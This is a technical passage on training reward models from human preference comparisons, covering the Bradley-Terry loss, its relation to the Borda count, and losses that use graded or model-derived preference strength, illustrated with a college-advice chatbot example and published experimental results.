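The right side is the average number of wins $a$ would get from one comparison with each rival, and the left side is the number the model predicts. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides includes $a$ itself in the left sum, which becomes $G(r_a)$, where $G(s) = \sum_c \sigma(s - r_c)$ is the same function for every response and always rises with $s$. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a solution exists and doesn't change the ranking.

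The paper's motivating example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high-income parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| | Essay tips (Q) | Vaguer essay tips (R) | Pell Grant information (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 80% of users | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
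| Utility for 20% of users | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Average utility | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Everyone prefers Q to R, and 80% of people prefer both Q and R to P, so Q's average win rate is 90%. The fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks P last, even though P has the highest average utility.

Solving the equations puts Q 1.9 points above R and R 0.7 points above P. These scores imply that Q beats R 87% of the time (the true figure is 100%), Q beats P 93% of the time (truly 80%) and R beats P 67% of the time (truly 80%). The model gets every pair wrong but matches each response's average win rate, which is all the equations require.

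### Why intensity drops out

The labels would be the same whether the Pell Grant information were worth 1.1 or 1,000 to the minority, but its average utility would differ. Ranked by average utility, P is last if the minority values it at less than 2.5, second if they value it at between 2.5 and 5, and first above that. All three cases produce identical labels, so no method can use the labels alone to distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any algorithm that learns from such comparisons gets the order of average utilities wrong for some preferences.

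They also showed that the Borda count replaces intensity with percentiles. It converts each person's utility for a response into a percentile among that person's own utilities, then averages the percentiles. The minority ranks P first, so P already gets the highest possible percentile from them, however strongly they prefer it.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can have advantages. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. With percentiles, people also can't gain influence by exaggerating how much they care.

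The ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. Polarising responses break this condition. In a counterexample from the same paper, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has 2 for everyone. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and average utility gives the same order. But the fit ranks B first, because A wins only 60% of its comparisons while B wins 65% on average, from 40% against A and 90% against C.

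A bold story that some readers love and others dislike is in A's position. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this property of the loss could help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", but this is a prediction from the theory, not a measurement.

### The choice of comparisons affects the ranking

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair once, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts red on top even though three of the five people like blue best. Without the comparisons involving green, the least popular colour, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two.

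The candidates compared in reward modelling are whatever responses the developers' models happened to write, and adding several similar ones can change which response ranks first.

Unequal sampling can also change the order of the scores. Suppose the college chatbot's developers compare Q with R and Q with P, but never R with P. Users prefer Q to P by 80%, which puts P 1.4 points below Q. They prefer Q to R unanimously, which keeps pushing R down relative to Q until it falls below P, although 80% of users prefer R to P. The InstructGPT team avoided this problem within each prompt by using every pair from each ranking. Datasets in which each response appears in only one comparison lack this protection.

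The theorem also assumes that the scores can take any values. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward that is linear in fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda count. For a neural network trained on limited data, the theorem is better read as describing the direction in which the loss pushes the scores than the exact scores the network learns.

### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

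Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, a problem voting theorists have long known about. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who like blue best still rank blue first but falsely rank green above red. Red drops from 7 points to 5, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

An annotator needs some idea of how others will vote to misreport preferences effectively, and one person in a large pool has little effect. The incentive to misreport is probably stronger for users who rate a chatbot they rely on than for contractors who will never use it. Repeat tests wouldn't detect misreporting, because someone who always gives the same false answer looks consistent.

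### Strong preference or wide agreement

A large score gap can mean that one response is much better, or that nearly everyone agrees it is slightly better. If two versions of a story differ only by a typo and 99% of readers prefer the clean one, its score should be 4.6 points higher. If one of two different stories deeply moves 70% of readers, while the other 30% find it slightly worse than its rival, the gap should be 0.85. The typo produces the larger gap because more readers agree about it, even though it matters less.

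When every labeller prefers the same response, no finite gap between the two responses' scores fits the labels best. With no opposing votes to narrow it, the gap keeps growing during training, though ever more slowly. If the gap could move freely, raising the predicted probability of that preference from 99% to 99.9% would take about ten times as much training as reaching 99% did.

In practice, something other than the annotators' preferences stops the growth, such as the end of training or a penalty on large scores. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(r_1^2 + r_2^2)$, the same unanimous labels for a pair produce a gap of 3.9 if $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 5.8 if $\lambda$ is 0.001. If the weight $\beta$ of the Kullback-Leibler penalty is 1 and the starting model writes both responses equally often, the best policy writes the winner 49 times as often as the loser with the first gap and 330 times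 as often with the second.

A unanimous vote from a few annotators is also weak evidence that almost everyone prefers a response. If 75% of people prefer it, four random annotators will all choose it 32% of the time.

### Sensitivity near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) showed in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that large gaps between scores make other predictions unstable. Odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so the win rates of $i$ against $k$ and of $k$ against $j$ determine the win rate of $i$ against $j$.

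Suppose annotators compare two good stories, $i$ and $j$, only with a bad one, $k$, and $j$ beats $k$ 98% of the time. If the model learns that $i$ beats $k$ 98.01% of the time, it predicts that $i$ has about a 50% chance of beating $j$. If it learns 99.99% instead, the predicted chance is 99.5%. Yet the two estimates for $i$ differ by only about two labels in 100 comparisons with $k$.

Comparisons with a clearly bad response are therefore weak evidence of which of two good responses people prefer. Annotators would have to compare the good ones directly. Changing the link function doesn't help, because Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the same sensitivity appears with any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting rankings of three or more responses reduces the sensitivity, but such rankings cost more to collect.

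Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a small change in one preference can cause a large change in another by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. The second animal's win rate against the third varied from 0 to 100% between runs, and no example compared the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the second animal's win rate against the third from 0 to 5% should raise the first animal's win rate against the third from 0 to 84%. In the trained models, the first animal's win rate against the third did swing from near 0 to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that existing biases in the language model and difficulties in training caused the mismatch.

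### When only the order matters

Distorted gaps are harmless if developers use the scores only to pick the best of several responses, because the winner stays the same as long as the order does. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and argue that it is sufficient for such uses. It isn't sufficient for reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, where the size of the gap determines how far the policy moves.

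The proof assumes that a true score exists and that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the true scores are further apart. Under these assumptions, a model that matches more than 85% of the labels must also agree with the true order. The proof doesn't cover InstructGPT's reward models, which matched about 72%.

Developers who only need to rank responses don't need the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples, the winning response and the losing one, and training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The score is the classifier's log-odds that a response wins.

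They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, two datasets (the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data and five random seeds. Each run used one of three reward models: a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, or a classifier built from decision trees. They used an existing reward model in place of annotators and added errors to between 5% and 38% of its labels. To grade a new reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt, then scored that response with the existing model.

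The classifiers generally outperformed the Bradley-Terry model. Their performance fell less as labelling errors increased, and they did better with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Performance also improved when the simulated annotator compared responses to different prompts, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar. People may find such comparisons harder, since it is unclear what it means to prefer a poem to an answer about tax.

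All the labels in these runs came from a single scale plus noise, so the experiment doesn't test disagreement in taste. The classifier wouldn't help with such disagreement either, because it estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, which is the Borda count again. For the college chatbot, it would give log-odds of 2.2 for Q, −0.4 for R and −1.4 for P, so the Pell Grant information would still rank last.

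### Learning the curve from data

The logistic curve may be the wrong shape. If careless clicks cap real win rates at 95%, a curve that rises to 100% will fit the strongest preferences poorly. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve along with the scores. The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and sorts the pairs by score gap. Wherever a larger gap goes with a lower observed win rate, it merges the neighbouring pairs and assigns them their average win rate, so the curve never falls. It then refits the scores with the new curve and repeats.

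The error on the training data never rises between rounds, but the method may not find the best overall solution. The learned curve can have flat stretches, where players with different scores have equal chances of winning, so Yamasaki recommends ranking players by Borda count rather than score. The method improved predictions and rankings in tests on synthetic data and on results from football, baseball and tennis.

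Yamasaki did not test the method on language models. Preference data would be a harder case, since the method learns from observed win rates, which single labels don't provide. A better link function also can't fix the college example, because the misfit comes from mixing two groups of people. Q scores above R and R above P, so the gap between Q and P is the widest. Any rising link function must then give Q at least as high a win rate against P as against R, but the real rates are 80% against P and 100% against R.

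### What comparisons cannot determine

Intensity can matter even when everyone agrees. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as the voters and a model's possible strategies as the candidates. To apply this to the college example, suppose all users agree, but a paragraph about grants is worth 10 on 20% of prompts and nothing on the rest. If the model can't tell which prompts are which, it has to use one strategy for all of them. A single annotator who never makes a mistake would produce the same win rates as before, and the fit would again rank the grant paragraph last.

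Zhao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that learns only from comparisons, even with unlimited noise-free labels. For any such method and any starting model, there are utilities for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion, a similar ratio for users who disagree, as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. In the college example, distortion is 2, because the best response has an average utility of 2 and the top-ranked one has an average of 1.

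This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how much is lost on ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues give limited evidence that the result matters in practice. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one of which included backtracking to check earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, usually preferred the answer without backtracking. Backtracking wastes time on most problems but corrects the answer on a few, so one-to-one comparisons undervalue it.

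Noise in people's choices can restore some of the missing information. If people choose at random exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, a 73% win rate implies a utility difference of 1, and earlier work used this to show that training on comparisons can find the best policy. Zhao and colleagues object that developers can't verify the relation between noise and strength of preference, and would have to know its form in advance. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the utilities instead of the ratio of their exponentials, the worst-case loss is still large and grows in proportion to $m$.

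Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that needs only about $(\log m)^2$ numerical judgements to keep the loss within a constant factor. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill (2025) proved a similar impossibility result and collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response.

Other theoretical work is more favourable to standard training. Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Under that assumption, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), RLHF follows the majority on each pair and ranks first any response that beats all the others. With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is one person's choice, so the guarantee seems to apply more to the collected labels than to the population behind them.

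The two results are compatible because they use different standards. In the college example, the fit agrees with the majority on every pair, yet its top-ranked response has half the average utility of the best one. Standard training works fairly well in a case like this for developers who want the majority's choice, but those who want the greatest average benefit need information that the comparisons don't contain.

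### Whether a richer representation helps

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a model that predicts every true win rate exactly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, so a larger model can reduce it by distinguishing more responses. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single set of scores can match, however large the model.

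In one example with three responses, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish A from C must give them the same score, so it misses the preference for C over A. A model that distinguishes all three still can't reproduce the cycle by giving each response a single score. In tests on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

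That doesn't mean developers should prefer a cruder reward model. A scorer with more detailed features can always reproduce the cruder model's scores by giving the extra detail no weight, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, its loss can't be higher. In the three-response example, the lowest excess loss is 0.057 per comparison with either representation. The intermediate optimum in the experiments therefore probably reflects how the team fitted the scores. More detail about the responses can't remove the part of the loss that comes from hidden context, because it doesn't include who is judging them.

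## Training with preference strength that annotators report

A choice between two responses doesn't show how much better the winner is, so many annotation forms let annotators choose a grade such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Developers most often reduce these grades to chosen and rejected before training, and Lambert notes that no way of using them has become standard. Developers who keep the grades can subtract a margin from the score gap, give strong preferences more weight, replace the label for the winner with a probability that it is better, or model the grades directly.

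### A margin inside the logistic function

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of open language models, added a margin $m$ to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

The margin depends on the annotator's grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's scale had four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and that the team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for them.

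The gradient weight becomes $1-\sigma(d-m)$. If the chosen story already scores 1 point above the rejected one, margins of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so a larger margin keeps the two scores moving apart for longer. The gap can grow past the margin, because the weight is still 0.50 when the gap reaches it. A label that no other label contradicts keeps widening the gap, as it does under the plain loss. The margin loss never penalizes a gap for being too large, even when the label is only "slightly better".

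Meta found that the margin improved its helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. The final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of pairs in the lowest grade. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin a year later because it helped less as the dataset grew. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss had a better average score than several losses that widen the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses.

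### Margins and ties

A margin also changes what the scores mean. Suppose every comparison has the same margin of 1, and the first story scores 1 point above the second. The loss then gives the first story a probability of $\sigma(1-1) = 0.50$ of winning and the second a probability of $\sigma(-1-1) = 0.12$, which add up to 0.62 instead of 1.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model assigns the remaining 0.38 to ties. In their model, a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $m$:

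$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d-m), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-d-m), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-m) - \sigma(-d-m).$$

Training with a constant margin is therefore the same as fitting the Rao-Kupper model to data with the ties left out. If the annotation form has no tie option, the model still assigns probability to ties, and the fitted reward gaps grow to compensate. When 73% of annotators choose the first story, the plain loss gives a reward gap of 1, but a constant margin of 1 raises it to 1.65. Anyone who reads that gap as a Bradley-Terry probability will expect 84% of people to prefer the first story. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight 1 and a starting model that writes both stories equally often, the larger gap also makes the best policy write the first story 5.2 times as often as the second, up from 2.7 times.

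Roger Davidson's 1970 model handles ties without this side effect. It gives a tie a strength proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, so that

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. At a gap of 1, with ties again at 38%, the first story wins 45% of the time and the second 17%. Leaving out the ties, the first story wins 73% of the time, exactly as in the plain Bradley-Terry model. Davidson's version is therefore easier to interpret if annotators can call a tie. Both models belong to the score-difference family that Fang and colleagues describe, so neither can represent cyclic preferences.

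### More weight for strong preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma(d).$$

If $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the gradient weights at a reward gap of 1 are 0.27, 0.54 and 0.81. Weighting a "much better" pair by 3 has the same effect as training on it three times.

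Wang and colleagues collected graded comparisons of the responses in HelpSteer2 and used them to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but only by a small amount, and the team picked each run's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable. The three losses did about equally well in DPO. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with a fixed reference, win rates ranged from 40.4% to 41.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

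The annotation guidelines make these results hard to apply to taste. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" if the difference was minor or "a matter of personal preference", and "much better" if, for example, one answer was correct and the other wasn't. An annotator who loved one of two competent poems would have had to call it slightly better, and the scaled loss would give that label a third of the weight of one about a factual error. Annotators were also supposed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, which builds a preference for brevity into the labels.

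The team also removed much of the disagreement between annotators. It kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where these still differed by more than two points, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering is sensible for data about correctness, but for stories or advice it removes many of the pairs on which tastes differ.

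### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the single winner with a probability $p$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The net push on the gap $d$ is $p - \sigma(d)$, which is zero when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals $p$. If three of four annotators choose the first story, $p$ is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. At a gap of 1, the push is about 0.02.

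Training on the four votes separately gives the same average gradient, so a soft label of this kind stores the votes compactly but adds no information to a dataset that already keeps all of them. Zhang and colleagues' results on split votes also apply here. Their standard reward models trained on every vote still didn't reliably distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

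Some developers base the probability on the grade instead. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme that assigns 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades, from strongest to weakest. This treats the strength of a preference as if it were the share of readers who hold it. In the typo example, 99% of readers prefer the clean story, so its score is 4.6 points higher. If everyone calls their preference slight and "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the labels average 0.745 and the gap shrinks to 1.07. The smaller gap may be a better measure of how much the typo matters, but it no longer predicts how many readers prefer the clean version.

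*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that graded labels have statistical advantages over binary ones if the numerical labels average out to the true probability that people prefer the response. The paper calls this assumption "wisdom of the crowd". The typo labels violate it. Developers who have many labels for some pairs can test the assumption by comparing the average label with the vote share.

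### Modelling the grades directly

Afsharrad and colleagues treat the grades as ordered categories and learn the boundaries between them along with the scores. The probability that a label falls in the category between boundaries $a$ and $b$ is

$$P(\text{label between } a \text{ and } b) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d).$$

Suppose a score gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as "slightly better", 1.5 to 2.5 as "better", and above 2.5 as "much better", with mirror-image boundaries for preferences in the other direction. A "slightly better" label then moves the gap towards 1, the middle of its interval, whether the gap starts above or below 1. With only one boundary on each side of zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model. The method needs a penalty on large boundaries, because if every training pair's gap lies within its label's interval, scaling up all scores and boundaries by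 the same factor keeps lowering the loss.

The table compares the methods on a pair whose score gap is already 1. The first three columns show how strongly each grade pushes the gap up.

| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Gap at which an unopposed label stops pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin of 0, 1 or 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | Never |
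| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 | Never |
| Soft label of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.10, 1.73 or 2.94 |
| Ordinal, with the boundaries above | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1, 2 or never |

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. The version with mirror-image boundaries had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. When trained on HelpSteer2, it came first on RewardBench with Llama (84.3 against 80.2 for the margin loss) but tied for last with Zephyr. They trained every model for eight passes over the data. Wang and colleagues saw Bradley-Terry models overfit after one pass, so the long training may have put the older losses at a disadvantage.

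The ordinal model predicts the grade as well as the winner. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons with seven possible labels, it got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one step. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted boundaries to the other models after training, and the best of these got 16.1% and 48.7%. These baselines are weak, because answering "equal" every time would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time, going by the mix of labels that Wang and colleagues report. The ordinal model also beats this, but by a smaller margin.

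Its errors on RewardBench also looked smaller. When it scored the wrong response higher, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. But the two models' scores may differ in overall spread, so part of the improvement could be due to a difference in scale.

### What happens to a strong minority

Graded labels record some of the preference strength that plain comparisons leave out. In the college example, 80% of users would slightly prefer the essay tips to the Pell Grant information, and the other 20% would much prefer the grant information. If annotators compare only these two responses, training with the plain loss scores the tips 1.39 points higher. For the values in the table, this lead falls to 1.15 with margins, 0.48 with the ordinal model, 0.45 with soft labels and 0.29 with weights.

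The margin has little effect because a dissenting label's gradient weight is already 0.80 when the plain loss reaches its minimum, and it can't exceed 1. With Wang and colleagues' margins of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the majority's lead actually grows to 2.1.

None of these methods ranks the grant information first, although its average utility is twice as high. The weighted loss would rank it first if "much better" counted more than four times as much as "slightly better". The minority's preference is nine times as strong in this example, but developers can't infer that ratio from the labels because the highest grade covers everything from fairly strong to overwhelming preferences.

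Weighting labels by reported strength also gives some annotators more influence than others, a problem that the Borda count avoids. An annotator who calls every preference "much better" has up to three times the influence of one who always chooses "slightly better". Developers can limit this by dividing each label's weight by its annotator's average weight, though this also removes real differences in how strongly people feel.

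### When people use the scale differently

Annotators who agree on the winner may still choose different grades, because one person's "better" is another's "much better". Learned boundaries can adapt if everyone is too generous or too cautious in the same way, but fixed margins and weights can't. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved training labels by one grade to imitate this kind of error, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 on the original labels. Shared boundaries don't correct for differences between individuals. Learning separate boundaries for each annotator would be a natural extension, but it needs many labels from each person, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test it.

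Reported preference strength captures information that subtracting two ratings can miss. In Wang and colleagues' data, the two measures had a correlation of 0.90, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A margin calculated from the ratings would be zero for these pairs. The team's early attempts to turn ratings into comparisons also worked poorly for Bradley-Terry training. Training a model to predict the helpfulness ratings directly worked better, reaching 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the scaled loss.

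Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the strength that some annotators report predicts whether another annotator will agree with them. They used HelpSteer3, a larger dataset with the same grades. For each pair, they set aside one annotator and kept the pair only if the others all preferred the same response. The annotator they had set aside agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

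The perfect agreement may be a result of filtering. Wang and colleagues removed HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels differed by more than two points. If HelpSteer3 was filtered the same way, none of the stronger pairs could include an annotator who preferred the other response. An average above 1.5 requires at least one label of 2 or 3, which is at least three points from the mildest opposing label, −1. Repeating the test on unfiltered labels would show whether filtering explains the agreement.

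### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid grades altogether. An annotator sees two comparisons, each with its chosen and rejected response, and says which preference is stronger. The two comparisons can have different prompts. If $d_s$ is the score gap for the stronger preference and $d_w$ the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

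$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(d_s - \text{sg}[d_w]\big).$$

The weaker gap is the margin for the stronger one. The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat $d_w$ as a fixed number. Without it, the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker gap or even reversing that preference. If the gaps are 1 and 0.5, the stronger comparison gets a gradient weight of 0.38 and the weaker one gets no update.

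Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO, where the gaps come from the policy's own probabilities. To keep training stable, they limited the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculated it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. They built two training sets from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses, and treated the preference with the larger score difference as the stronger one:

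- Iterative sampling pairs every preference with two weaker ones, so all preferences get about equal attention.
- Random sampling pairs preferences by chance, so strong preferences are more often the side that gets updated.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. UltraRM, a larger reward model that its developers had also trained on UltraFeedback, judged the win rates.

| Training method | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Win rate against plain DPO |
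|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | n/a |
| DPO with score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling gave the most accurate predictions, but random sampling led to better responses, which made it the better choice here for training a policy. Chittepu and colleagues explain that iterative sampling fits more of the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones. Random sampling beat ordinary margins by only about one point, and each figure had an uncertainty of about one point.

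An experiment with noisy labels casts doubt on the 80% figure. When the team flipped half of the strength labels at random, which made them uninformative, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly. The accuracy gain therefore probably comes from which comparisons the method samples. The labels did affect the responses, since both versions' win rates fell as the noise increased.

In a more realistic test, the team sampled 5,000 preferences, paired them at random and had GPT-4.1 judge which preference in each pair was stronger. They discarded the 7.9% of pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled as ties. Its judgements matched the order of the score differences in 75.4% of the remaining pairs. The resulting policy won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the policy trained with score-based margins won 56.9%. Its accuracy was 63.0%, close to the 62.8% for plain DPO.

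Some of that advantage may come from longer training, because the method used about twice as many training examples as the other methods. On the full dataset, the team gave the others a second pass to match the number of steps, and none matched its performance. The team reports no such control for the small datasets, where the gains were largest. In a run with 7,500 preferences, the method's win rate was 57% with one pair per preference, below the 60% for score-based margins, and 77% with four pairs per preference.

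No human supplied these strength labels. Human annotators would have to read two prompts and four responses for each judgement, which is slow for stories. Because the preferences are subjective, an annotator may also disagree with one of the two, and the experiments don't address this. Someone who likes the rejected poem better can't sensibly say how strongly the other poem is preferred. It would be safer to ask each person to compare only their own preferences, which would also keep differences in how people use a scale from affecting the labels.

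### Adjusting the margin for uncertainty

A "much better" label may deserve less trust on a vague prompt than on a clear one. Khorasani and colleagues add a scale $q$ for each prompt and compare two ways of combining it with the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{q} - m\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-m}{q}\right).$$

The first, "advantage-only", divides only the score gap by the scale. The second, "whole-residual", subtracts the margin from the gap and then divides the result by the scale. With a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the first loss gives a predicted probability of one half at a gap of 2. The second gives one half at a gap of 1, as an ordinary margin loss does, but its predicted probability is half as sensitive as the ordinary loss's to changes in the gap near that point.

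Most prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and calculated each policy's gaps for comparisons on the prompts it hadn't seen. They then trained a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. The scale tends to be larger where the preliminary gap falls short of the margin. This could be because the prompt is vague or because the preliminary policy learned badly, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures annotators' uncertainty.

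Response length also distorts the scale, because the DPO gap adds up contributions from every token. The strongest version of the method divides each response's contribution by its length. It won 65.3% of comparisons with plain DPO in a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 prompts. The same method with the scale fixed at 1 won 56.6%, so the learned scale seems to help. Without the length correction, the whole-residual loss won 55.8% and an ordinary margin won 54.8%, but this difference is well within the uncertainty. A reward model judged all these comparisons, each method had only one training run, and the five preliminary policies require extra compute.

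All the margins here depend on grades from annotators. Developers can also calculate margins without grades, from a model's own predictions, as in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024).

### Matching the loss to the labels

| Labels | Suitable loss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several votes per pair, no grades | Soft label equal to the vote share, or each vote as its own example | With few votes, the share is a rough estimate |
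| Votes with a tie option | Davidson, or Rao-Kupper if a threshold for naming a winner seems realistic | Annotators may use "tie" to mean "unsure" |
| Grades on a comparative scale | Ordinal likelihood | Shared boundaries hide differences between annotators |
| Grades, where strong feelings should count for more | Scaled loss, with weights evened out across annotators | People can gain influence by exaggerating |
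| Separate ratings of each response | A model trained to predict the ratings | Equal ratings can hide a consistent preference |
| Judgements of which preference is stronger | Preference over preferences, with random pairs | Nobody has tested it with human strength labels |

The table omits the fixed margin because it is not clearly the right choice for any of these kinds of label. It is easy to try because it adds only one term to the code, but developers have to choose its size themselves, and the resulting reward gaps no longer correspond to ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities.

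## Deriving the margin from the model's own predictions

Grading takes annotators extra effort, and many preference datasets don't include grades. Several teams therefore calculate a margin for each comparison from a model's own predictions. Some use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two responses, and others use the gap between a reward model's scores. Most put the margin $m$ into the same loss, $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, but they disagree about which comparisons should get the largest margins.

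### The act-adaptive margin

Fang, Chen and colleagues developed a margin for subjective tasks such as role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. They first posted the method in May 2025 as ChARM. Their 2026 paper, *Act-Adaptive Margin*, proposes two versions, neither of which needs extra annotation. The 2025 method has four steps.

1. Keep the layer that generates text. A standard reward model replaces this layer with one that outputs a score, but here the network has both.
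2. Measure how predictable each response is. The language-modelling loss $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. A lower loss means more predictable text.
3. Subtract the chosen response's loss from the rejected response's loss to get the margin, $m = \ell_r - \ell_c$.
4. Train the scores with this margin, and add an ordinary language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.01 so that the text-generating layer keeps working.

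Suppose the rejected reply has a loss of 2.6 and the chosen reply has a loss of 2.0, so the margin is 0.6. At a score gap of 0.5, this margin raises the gradient weight from 0.38 to 0.52. If the annotator had picked the other reply, the margin would be −0.6, and the weight at the same gap would fall to 0.25. The gradient weight is therefore about twice as large when the annotator picks the more predictable reply.

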